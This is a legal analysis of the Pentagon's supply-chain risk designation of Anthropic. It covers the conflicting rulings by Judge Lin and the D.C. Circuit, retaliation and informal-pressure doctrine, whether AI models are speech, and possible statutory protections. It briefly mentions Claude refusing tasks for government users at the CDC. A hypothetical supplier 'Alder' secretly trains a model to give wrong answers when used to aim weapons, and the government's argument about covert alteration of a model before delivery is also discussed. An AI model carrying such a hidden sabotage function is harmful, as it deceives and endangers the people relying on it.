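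The government had also broken the required procedure. Before excluding a contractor under Section 3252, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, make the two written findings, and explain the decision to congressional committees. These steps replace the hearing that contractors normally get. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had announced the result four days before he signed the determination. The risk analysis came from the chief information officer and the memo by Michael, whose field was research and engineering. The department did not describe any less intrusive measures it had considered, either in the record, including the memo, or in the letters to Congress. The government conceded procedural errors, and Lin held that they were not harmless.

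The ban on all commercial activity far exceeded the statute. Section 3252 covers purchases for certain sensitive systems. It does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or make contractors end unrelated business with it. Lin set aside the designation on these statutory grounds. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI vendor. Her ruling gave Anthropic much of the protection that Rowan, the imagined supplier to a health agency, would need.

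### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a supplier excluded under section 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic did so on 9 March, the same day it sued in California. The D.C. Circuit issued its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

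Katsas read "otherwise manipulate" neutrally, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition for rehearing. On this reading, training Claude to refuse some tasks satisfies the definition whatever Anthropic's reasons, because the company is controlling the product's design in a way that denies the customer certain functions. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, quotes Katsas as calling such manipulation a "certainty" rather than merely a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

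He accepted that Lin could reasonably have reached the opposite result under section 3252, because "adversary" and "subvert" more clearly imply hostile intent. Congress could have copied the 2010 wording in 2018 but chose broader words, which is good evidence for his view.

The majority also thought the Pentagon had practical grounds for concern. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute about whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions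 through model training", the Pentagon could fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage".

Lin had seen less significance in these episodes. The refusals in her record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor on Claude's use in the military operation. Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

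The judges' factual findings conflict less than they first appear to. Lin considered a finished model running on a Pentagon system, which Anthropic cannot access. Katsas considered the earlier training, when Anthropic decides what the model will refuse. The government had similarly argued in California that the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Proof that there is no backdoor does not rule that out, and neither would a new contract, since a developer that accepted all lawful uses could still train its model to refuse some of them. Testing each model before use would address the worry more directly, and Lin observed that the government had not explained why its tests would miss such a problem. At the hearing in May, Rao had doubted whether anyone could know how the model would behave, saying "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals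 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson relied on a traditional rule called *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), under which a general term at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific terms before it. For example, a courtroom notice that bans "guns, knives or other dangerous items" would not normally cover a cup of hot coffee, although coffee can burn. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson would confine it to intentionally subversive or deceptive acts. Under that reading, the law would not cover Anthropic's open restrictions.

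She also objected that the majority's reading makes the words about sabotage and malice redundant, because if any control over a product's design counts as manipulation, the definition already covers saboteurs. Katsas answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, once among the acts and once among their effects, and does not imply bad intent in both places. He can also point to "extract data", which carries no express requirement of malice. Still, Congress would have had little reason to keep the word "maliciously" if it were indifferent to motive, so each side has a respectable textual argument. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

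Henderson wrote that, under the ruling, contractors with lawful restrictions of their own would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not think Congress meant a law against sabotage by foreign adversaries to apply to an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

### Narrower measures and the urgency finding

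A broad definition would matter less if the other requirements of section 4713 were strict. Besides identifying a risk, Hegseth had to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. One obvious less intrusive measure was to end Anthropic's contract and buy from another company. The Pentagon could also have kept Claude out of weapons and surveillance systems while allowing it for office work.

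Anthropic argued that the designation, unlike an ordinary termination, branded it a threat to the country. The majority was sceptical, noting reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated security reasons would have carried the same stigma. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break", because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty.

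There is a fair case for doing more than cancelling Anthropic's own contract, because a contractor might still build Claude into equipment that it sells to the Pentagon. But that supports excluding Claude from the equipment concerned, and does not explain why every Pentagon use had to end. A narrower measure nearly always takes an agency more work than a complete ban. If the extra work is enough to make the narrower measure unavailable, the requirement that no such measure be available will seldom stop a designation.

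Hegseth also found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, but an agency head who makes this finding may act first and hear the supplier later. Anthropic learned of the exclusion after it took effect. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. The court had already heard oral argument by then. Anthropic filed a second petition against the June decision, and the court joined it to the first.

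Urgency is hard to reconcile with the facts. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same two restrictions for about a year, and Hegseth's order kept it in service for up to six more months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction between requiring it to keep supplying Claude and banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A phase-out can be consistent with urgency if the department needs time to replace something dangerous, but it is harder to see why Anthropic could not have had a week or two of that time to reply before the decision.

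The D.C. Circuit found no procedural shortfall serious enough to overturn the decision. According to the rehearing petition, the majority called the shortfalls harmless because hearing from Anthropic beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That may well be true, since he had announced on 27 February that the decision was final. But under this reasoning, an official benefits from making up his mind early, because a missed hearing is more likely to count as harmless when his decision is already firm.

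The same three judges had given heavy weight to the military's needs in April, when they refused to suspend the designation during the case. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict.

### Three suppliers under the two definitions

Suppose Rowan trains its model to refuse a use and discloses this in the contract. Under Lin's reading, Section 3252 does not apply to Rowan. Section 4713 applies under Katsas's reading, because the refusal controls what the product does, but not under Henderson's, because Rowan has deceived nobody. Removing the refusal from the model and keeping it only in the contract might not help Rowan. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were also contractual, and the majority held that the Pentagon could worry that Anthropic would later enforce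 them through training. Almost any company that trains its own models could enforce contractual limits this way.

A second company, Alder, promises the Pentagon an unrestricted model but secretly trains it to give wrong answers when someone uses it to aim a weapon. Katsas and Henderson would both apply section 4713. Section 3252 probably applies too, because Alder has maliciously introduced an unwanted function, though its lawyers might dispute that an American supplier acting on its conscience is an "adversary". Alder's conduct is far more dangerous than Rowan's because the Pentagon cannot plan around a refusal it does not know about. Under the majority's reading, however, both companies meet the definition, and Rowan's candour can help only if the Pentagon chooses to consider it.

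Hazel sells ordinary scheduling software and can send updates to its customers' computers. The National Law Review's contributors think the majority's reasoning could make this ability a supply chain risk, because an update can change how the program works. They think the same of a provider's ability to cut off customers who do not pay. The court did not decide either case. Under section 3252, the ability to send updates would not be enough by itself. But if a foreign intelligence service could take over Hazel's update system, that service would be the adversary, and the Pentagon could exclude Hazel's product even though Hazel had done nothing wrong. Congress wrote the 2010 law for this kind of danger. Anthropic's installed models do not pose it, because the company cannot update them remotely.

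Rowan's position is common among frontier developers. Training a model to refuse some requests is a standard safeguard, so on the majority's reading most of them could meet the definition. Whether one of them is excluded then depends on the remaining findings, which the court reviewed leniently. Officials can therefore designate a company for only the refusals they dislike. Under a statute that uses "subvert", a developer could protect itself by publishing its limits and keeping to them. That openness does not protect it under "manipulate", and a refusal trained into the model, which is technically the most effective safeguard, becomes the clearest ground for designation.

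The ruling does not force a developer to remove its restrictions. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon's business and work on other companies' Pentagon contracts. In practice, the exclusion may reach further than the law requires. The standard procurement clause bars contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review's contributors cannot tell whether this covers indirect support, such as an accounting tool. Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether to be safe, which would have an effect similar to the commercial ban that Lin struck down, even though no official had ordered it.

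### The pending appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. On 18 November the government filed its opposition, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the ruling covers trained refusals in general. Morse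 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

As of late November, the D.C. Circuit had not announced a decision on rehearing, and neither side appears to have gone to the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had not ruled either. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order there in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was also expected to appeal her final ruling. Even a complete victory for Anthropic in the Ninth Circuit would leave the section 4713 designation in force, because petitions under that law go to the D.C. Circuit.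 If the full D.C. Circuit declines to rehear the case, the broad meaning of "manipulate" will stand unless the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

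## Retaliation and informal pressure under the Constitution

Anthropic argued in both courts that the Pentagon had violated the Constitution, whatever the procurement laws allowed. Any developer can make such claims without a new statute. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says, and the Fifth Amendment usually requires a hearing before the government takes away something the company has a legal right to. Judge Lin accepted both claims in August, but the D.C. Circuit rejected them in September.

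### Punishment for speech, or a failed contract

Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California requires a company claiming retaliation to show that it engaged in constitutionally protected activity, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response. The burden then shifts to the government to show that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

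The government argued that nothing a company says in connection with contract negotiations is protected. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been discussing a public question: how far the government should use frontier AI. Amodei had published a long essay on it in January and given the *New York Times* an interview in February. The government did not dispute the second element of retaliation, deterrence. In a supporting brief, 38 people working in AI said the measures chilled professional debate about the technology's risks.

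Most of the argument was about motive. Michael, who had himself been negotiating with the company, wrote in his risk memo that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth announced the designation the day after Amodei's public refusal and accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded. The restrictions were not new, yet nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any distrust of the company until the dispute reached the press. And if Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, as government lawyers argued, signing the contract would not have removed the concern.

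The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. MeriTalk reports that, in the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential. The same three judges had called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Soon after Anthropic sued, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had also questioned whether the government was punishing speech.

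Both courts relied on the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic had criticised it in public. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that the criticism had not bothered officials much, especially since they had never retaliated during years of advocacy. Lin thought it showed that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's contract position and was punishing the company for the publicity instead. Her reading fits Michael's email of 4 March better, since he probably would not have described a deal as "very close" if the contract terms alone had made the company a threat. But the timing gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's reading, because the penalty came only when the deadline for accepting the terms ran out.

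The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin also reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. A dispute over one contract can explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 designation, which is easier to explain as a response to the refusal. The rulings still cannot be fully reconciled, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and Lin held that the one she reviewed was also retaliatory.

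The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under the *Pickering* test, named after a schoolteacher dismissed for criticising his school board, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply, because imposing a boycott on private companies is an exercise of sovereign power. She also held that Anthropic would win even if the test did apply. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

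Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for changing suppliers, but not for the measures that reached beyond the Pentagon.

This right protects what a developer says about a safety decision much better than it protects the decision itself. Officials might, for example, blacklist Rowan, the imagined supplier to a health agency, without publicity after it privately refuses to remove a safeguard. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech too, but her evidence of motive came mostly from officials' complaints about publicity, and Rowan would have little evidence of that kind. Under the D.C.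 Circuit's reasoning, the officials could also defend the blacklisting by saying that they acted because of the refusal.

*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) observes that Hegseth and Trump could have just ended the contract, and that their social media posts exposed their hostility. Officials who learn from the case to be more discreet would leave courts less evidence of such hostility. The September ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026).

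### A hearing before the penalty or after it

Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company whose reputation the government has damaged is entitled to a hearing only if the government has also taken away a legal right or benefit. Lin found that Anthropic met both conditions because officials had labelled it an adversary and it had lost its right to be considered for federal work. Anthropic had that right even though it had no right to win any particular contract.

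Courts decide when a hearing must take place by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden a fuller procedure would put on the government. Lin thought the risk of a mistake was high. If Michael had shown Anthropic his memo, the company could have corrected his claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The government could not cite secrecy as a reason, since it later filed the whole record in public.

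Urgency can justify the government acting before it gives notice. For example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money if warned of a freeze. Lin found no comparable danger, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude on its systems and could decline to do so.

She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from 18 August about Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a Chinese military company. The court held that before applying such a label, the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. Five weeks later, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, the same court held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough for Anthropic because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

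The two rulings on Anthropic differ partly because the courts saw different dangers. A hearing could easily have corrected a mistake about remote access. It would have done less to address the D.C. Circuit's concern, which was the refusals that Anthropic openly trains into its models, but it might still have produced a narrower remedy, such as extra testing before each installation.

Due process would not help much against informal government direction. An official who asks a developer to delay a launch does not publicly label the company or take away a contract, so the developer may have nothing to contest at a hearing.

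Anthropic also argued that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Lin blocked the government-wide ban because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. A similar order with a neutral explanation and proper notice would be much harder to challenge on constitutional grounds.

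### When a request becomes a threat

The law on informal pressure began with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. It sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its copies. The commission could not ban or seize anything, and the state argued that it had only given advice. The Supreme Court held that this was still unconstitutional censorship, because the distributor had not really been free to ignore the notices.

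*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a business relationship. According to the complaint, a New York regulator told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. To distinguish threats from persuasion, lower courts often consider four things: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Pressure can be unconstitutional even if the official only implies the consequences, and even if the violations she offers to overlook are real.

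In both cases, officials pressured one party and another sued. Publishers brought the Rhode Island case after the distributor gave in, and the NRA brought the New York case after the insurers did.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such a suit can be for third parties. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, and it did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. The plaintiffs needed to link a particular official's pressure to a particular restriction on their own posts. To get an order against future pressure, they also had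 to show that it was likely to happen again.

### Why a company that agrees rarely sues

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 followed a request from two White House offices two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic. OpenAI would have a mixed case under the four factors. Public accounts mention no raised voices or talk of a penalty, and the two offices do not license anything. But Altman also discussed the launch with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic and had the power to send another. A court must consider the context, including the recent penalty against OpenAI's closest rival.

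OpenAI would then have to prove that the threat changed its decision. The government's best evidence would be OpenAI's own statements. The company had given technical uncertainty as one reason for a phased release, and Altman had described his contacts with officials as collaborative. Companies have good reason to say such things while they need officials' goodwill, but a judge might take the statements at face value. Internal emails showing a planned open launch would help OpenAI, as would notes of the calls and staff testimony that the Fable shutdown came up when executives discussed whether to agree.

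Even a strong case might not be worth bringing. The restriction ended within two weeks, and a court would normally treat the dispute as moot after that. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a court to decide, but OpenAI would have to argue for it while asking the same officials to look at its next model. It would also have to hand over internal documents about the model's dangers. If it won, its competitors would share the benefit.

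A customer that wanted GPT-5.6 but did not get access would have less to fear from officials, but, as in *Murthy*, it would need to show that OpenAI would have given it access without the request. OpenAI's original plan for an open launch would support the customer's case, though the company could say that it had since become more cautious on its own.

A more basic obstacle is that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect only speech. If an official threatens a bakery to make it change its opening hours, the bakery cannot rely on these cases. A developer that relies on them has to show that officials were trying to suppress or punish expression, which raises the question of whether releasing a model is expression.

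### Whether a model is speech

The main precedent is an encryption case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A federal judge held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. The government meanwhile moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, the agency that wrote to Anthropic in 2026.

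In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts accept such rules only with strict safeguards, including a short deadline for the decision and quick review by a judge, and the encryption rules had neither. The panel stressed that its holding was narrow. It relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and did not claim that all software is expressive.

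The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed what remained in 2003. Like Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5, the case ended because the government changed its policy, and it left no binding appellate ruling on the point.

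In Anthropic's case, the *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by EFF, the Cato Institute and three other groups, argues that Claude's design and safeguards are protected speech. The argument has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to carry under its own content rules. By analogy, a developer that trains a model not to help with mass surveillance is making an editorial choice, and an order to remove the refusal would compel it to speak. Lin did not decide whether Claude's design and safeguards are protected speech. Her ruling protects Amodei's essays and statements, and she expressly left aside Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed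 the decision but noted that it left a broader issue open.

The counterargument is that running a model is conduct rather than speech. A model that breaks into a bank's network does so by producing text, but that does not make a law against break-ins a restriction on speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. Peter Salib goes further in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a model's answers do not communicate anything its makers meant to say. In a 2025 case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

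The argument for protection depends heavily on what the government restricts. A research paper about a model is plainly speech. Publishing a model's weights resembles Bernstein's publication of source code, since other researchers can study them, although nobody can read billions of numbers the way a cryptographer reads code. The argument is weaker for selling access over the internet, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because customers never see the model and mostly want work done. It is weakest for an agent that operates a computer by itself. Even where courts find speech, they are likely to uphold a rule that targets a dangerous function, serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more expression than it needs to.

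People who want safer AI also have reason to hesitate before relying on this argument. If releasing a model were fully protected speech, a careless developer could use the same right to challenge a law requiring tests before launch. The right would protect a developer's decision to release a model much more readily than it would support any public rule about when to withhold one.

### What a statute could add

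Congress could protect a developer's safety decision by statute, whether or not the decision counts as speech. As of late November 2026, no bill appears to offer AI developers a public log of officials' requests, a ban on threats, a presumption of retaliation, or a right to sue for damages over such pressure. Some social media bills contain similar ideas. Senator Rand Paul's Free Speech Protection Act, introduced in 2023, would bar federal employees from using their positions to censor protected speech, require reports on their contacts with online platforms, and let people sue. But a developer relying on such a law would still have to show that its model, or its refusal, was speech.

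A log of government requests would make informal pressure easier to prove. Officials who ask a developer to delay, restrict or change a model would record the date, the request, the reason and any legal power they were relying on. The developer would file its own copy, so that an entry missing from one side would be noticeable. Federal law already has a related rule for formal agency hearings, which requires officials to put improper private contacts with interested parties on the public record. Publication of log entries could wait until any security flaw involved is fixed. Customers excluded from GPT-5.6 would have learned from such a log who had asked for what. However, the log would not capture hints made in casual conversation.

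A ban on threats would have to cover unrelated favours, such as the export licence Larch was waiting for. The statute could forbid officials from linking a safety decision to any licence, contract, investigation or tariff that the law does not already connect with it.

Even with a log and a ban, motive would remain hard to prove, so a third provision could shift the burden of proof to the government, as federal whistleblower law does. Under that law, an employee can make an initial case by showing that the official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. For developers, the burden could shift when the government imposes a penalty soon after a developer refuses a request, for example within six months.

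The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the statute's wording important. If the statute presumed retaliation only for public criticism, the Pentagon could rebut the presumption by showing that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. That explanation would be an admission of retaliation if the statute protected the refusal itself. Agencies would still need to be free to end or decline the contract in dispute.

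Damages are the largest gap in present law. A company that sues a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act can get an unlawful order set aside but cannot recover damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. State officials are easier to sue, but after the NRA's victory in the Supreme Court, an appeals court held in 2025 that the New York regulator was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A statute could make the government itself liable, with a fixed minimum sum for each day of an unlawful restriction, so that a case would survive after officials lifted the restriction. It could give customers the same right, which might have given Legion LegalTech a reason to continue its suit after Fable 5 became available again.

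## Clauses that deny the government a power

The shortest way to protect a safety decision by law is a sentence stating what officials may not do. Order 14409 contains such a sentence about licensing AI models, but it is much narrower than the ban it appears to be. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without legally contradicting it.

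### The no-licensing sentence of 2 June

The sentence is section 3(c) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register. It provides that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Preclearance means a developer must get approval before launch. According to Lennett, the sentence was already in the May draft. It stayed in while officials cut the period of early government access from up to 90 days to 30.

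In this clause, "this section" means section 3, which sets up the classified testing of cyber capabilities and the voluntary framework. The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for compulsory licences, but it does not remove powers granted by other laws. For the June export controls, Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on the 2018 export-control statute, not section 3. Lawyers and critics have nevertheless read the clause as a general ban. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes it as an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing, and the Center for American Progress calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of it.

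Section 5 of the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. A president cannot create a licensing power by executive order unless Congress or the Constitution has given him one, so section 3(c) largely disclaims a power the order could not have granted. Trump could also have revoked or amended section 3(c) at any time.

The consultancy EY thought mandatory preclearance would probably need an act of Congress, except in procurement. Lutnick's letter suggests that an existing act may be enough, if courts accept his reading of it.

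The "contradiction" charge is stronger as a complaint about policy. Anthropic could comply with the licence requirement only by switching its models off, and an ordinary reader would think the order had ruled out something close to that. A developer planning a launch in early June might reasonably, but mistakenly, have relied on the sentence.

### Three strengths of clause

The weakest kind of denial is a construction clause, which tells courts how to read the law that contains it. In a statute on AI testing, it might read:

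> Nothing in this Act shall be construed to authorize any federal officer to require a developer to delay, restrict, modify or withdraw an AI model.

A clause denying the government a power has more effect in a statute than in an executive order, because a statute can create new powers, sometimes by accident. If Congress told CAISI to test every frontier model, the clause would stop CAISI from arguing that a duty to test implies a power to hold a model back until it passes. But the clause would not affect the 12 June letter, since Lutnick could still rely on the export-control statute.

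A prohibition forbids the act itself, whichever law the official relies on:

> Notwithstanding any other law, the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Defense and their subordinates may not require a developer to delay, restrict, modify or withdraw an AI model, or take any action that has that effect, except as this Act provides.

The clause needs the word "notwithstanding" because without it a court would try to apply both the new act and the export-control statute, and might let Commerce keep its licence requirement. The clause also needs the words about effect, because Lutnick demanded licences, not a withdrawal.

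The clause's list of officials omits the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Adding them would not be enough, because they made a request and the clause covers only requirements and actions. A broader version could cover threats by any federal officer or employee. It would also have to name the president, since courts are reluctant to apply a general statute to him unless the text clearly includes him.

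This prohibition would have made the 12 June letter unlawful, but Anthropic might have struggled to get a court to rule that way. The 2018 statute exempts export-control decisions from ordinary challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act. That leaves a narrow claim that an official acted entirely outside his powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The clause would give Anthropic a specific prohibition to cite, which a construction clause would not.

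Congress could settle the matter by adding a right to sue:

> A developer or customer harmed by a violation may sue the United States for damages and an injunction, and the court shall rule on any request for interim relief within three days.

The sentence names the United States because nobody can get damages from the federal government unless Congress has clearly consented. If this clause had been in force, Anthropic or a customer such as Legion LegalTech could have sued on 12 June and had an interim ruling by 15 June.

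A prohibition with a right to sue would also bind officials who had good reason to act, so the stronger the prohibition is, the more its exceptions matter. If Lutnick had held solid evidence that a foreign army was using Mythos 5 to attack power stations, the model clause would still have stopped him unless the act provided an exception.

### Phones, public broadcasting and encryption

Legislatures have already denied officials comparable powers over phone companies, public broadcasters and the makers of encrypted products. These laws seem to come up rarely in arguments about AI. Raul argues that the governance of frontier AI is a "major question" for Congress, and the Center for American Progress wants court review of any restriction on a model, but neither cites any of these laws. The parallels with AI are inferred from the laws' wording and are imperfect, partly because telephone and broadcasting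 companies have been regulated in detail for decades.

| Provision | What it denies officials | Form | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap-readiness law of 1994, 47 U.S.C. § 1002(b) | Power to require a specific design of communications equipment or services, or to stop a company from adopting one | Construction clause | A company, by objecting when the government seeks an order or by challenging regulations |
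| US public broadcasting law of 1967, 47 U.S.C. § 398 | Power to direct, supervise or control public broadcasting, apart from rules on equal employment | Construction clause | No right to sue of its own; parties rely on it in other suits |
| Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997, s 317ZG, added in 2018 | Power to make a company build a systemic weakness into encryption or similar protection, or to stop it from fixing one | Prohibition; a notice has no effect so far as it breaches the limit | A company, through an expert assessment or the courts; no right to damages |

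The American wiretap law requires phone companies to build networks that police can tap with legal authority. It also limits officials' power to dictate design, and that limit covers both kinds of interference that AI developers face. Applied to AI, it would deny officials the power to block Larch's factory model or to make Rowan remove its model's refusal. Order 14409 mentions only the power to block a model.

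Apple relied on this limit in 2016, after a federal magistrate in California ordered it to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. The government based its request on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple argued that Congress had denied law enforcement the power to dictate design. Prosecutors answered that the clause limited only what the wiretap law itself authorized, not what other laws allowed. The same answer applies to anyone who cites section 3(c) against the export-control letter. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

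In a drug case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused a similar request against Apple. He reasoned that Congress had legislated in detail on how companies must help the police but had left out this duty, so the government could not use a general statute to impose it. By the same logic, a detailed act on frontier AI with a construction clause against licensing might count against licensing under an older export law, even if the clause lacked the word "notwithstanding". An executive order cannot support that inference, because Congress did not write it. Orenstein's ruling was only one magistrate's view, and the government dropped its challenge to it after obtaining the phone's passcode.

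The public broadcasting clause was more clearly successful in court. Accuracy in Media, a conservative watchdog, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that two programmes on public television were unbalanced. The law required the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the private body that distributed federal money to stations, to support objective and balanced programming. In *Accuracy in Media v. FCC* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not enforce that standard against the corporation, relying partly on the clause against federal control. The case was an easy test in one respect, because the FCC itself had said it lacked the power.

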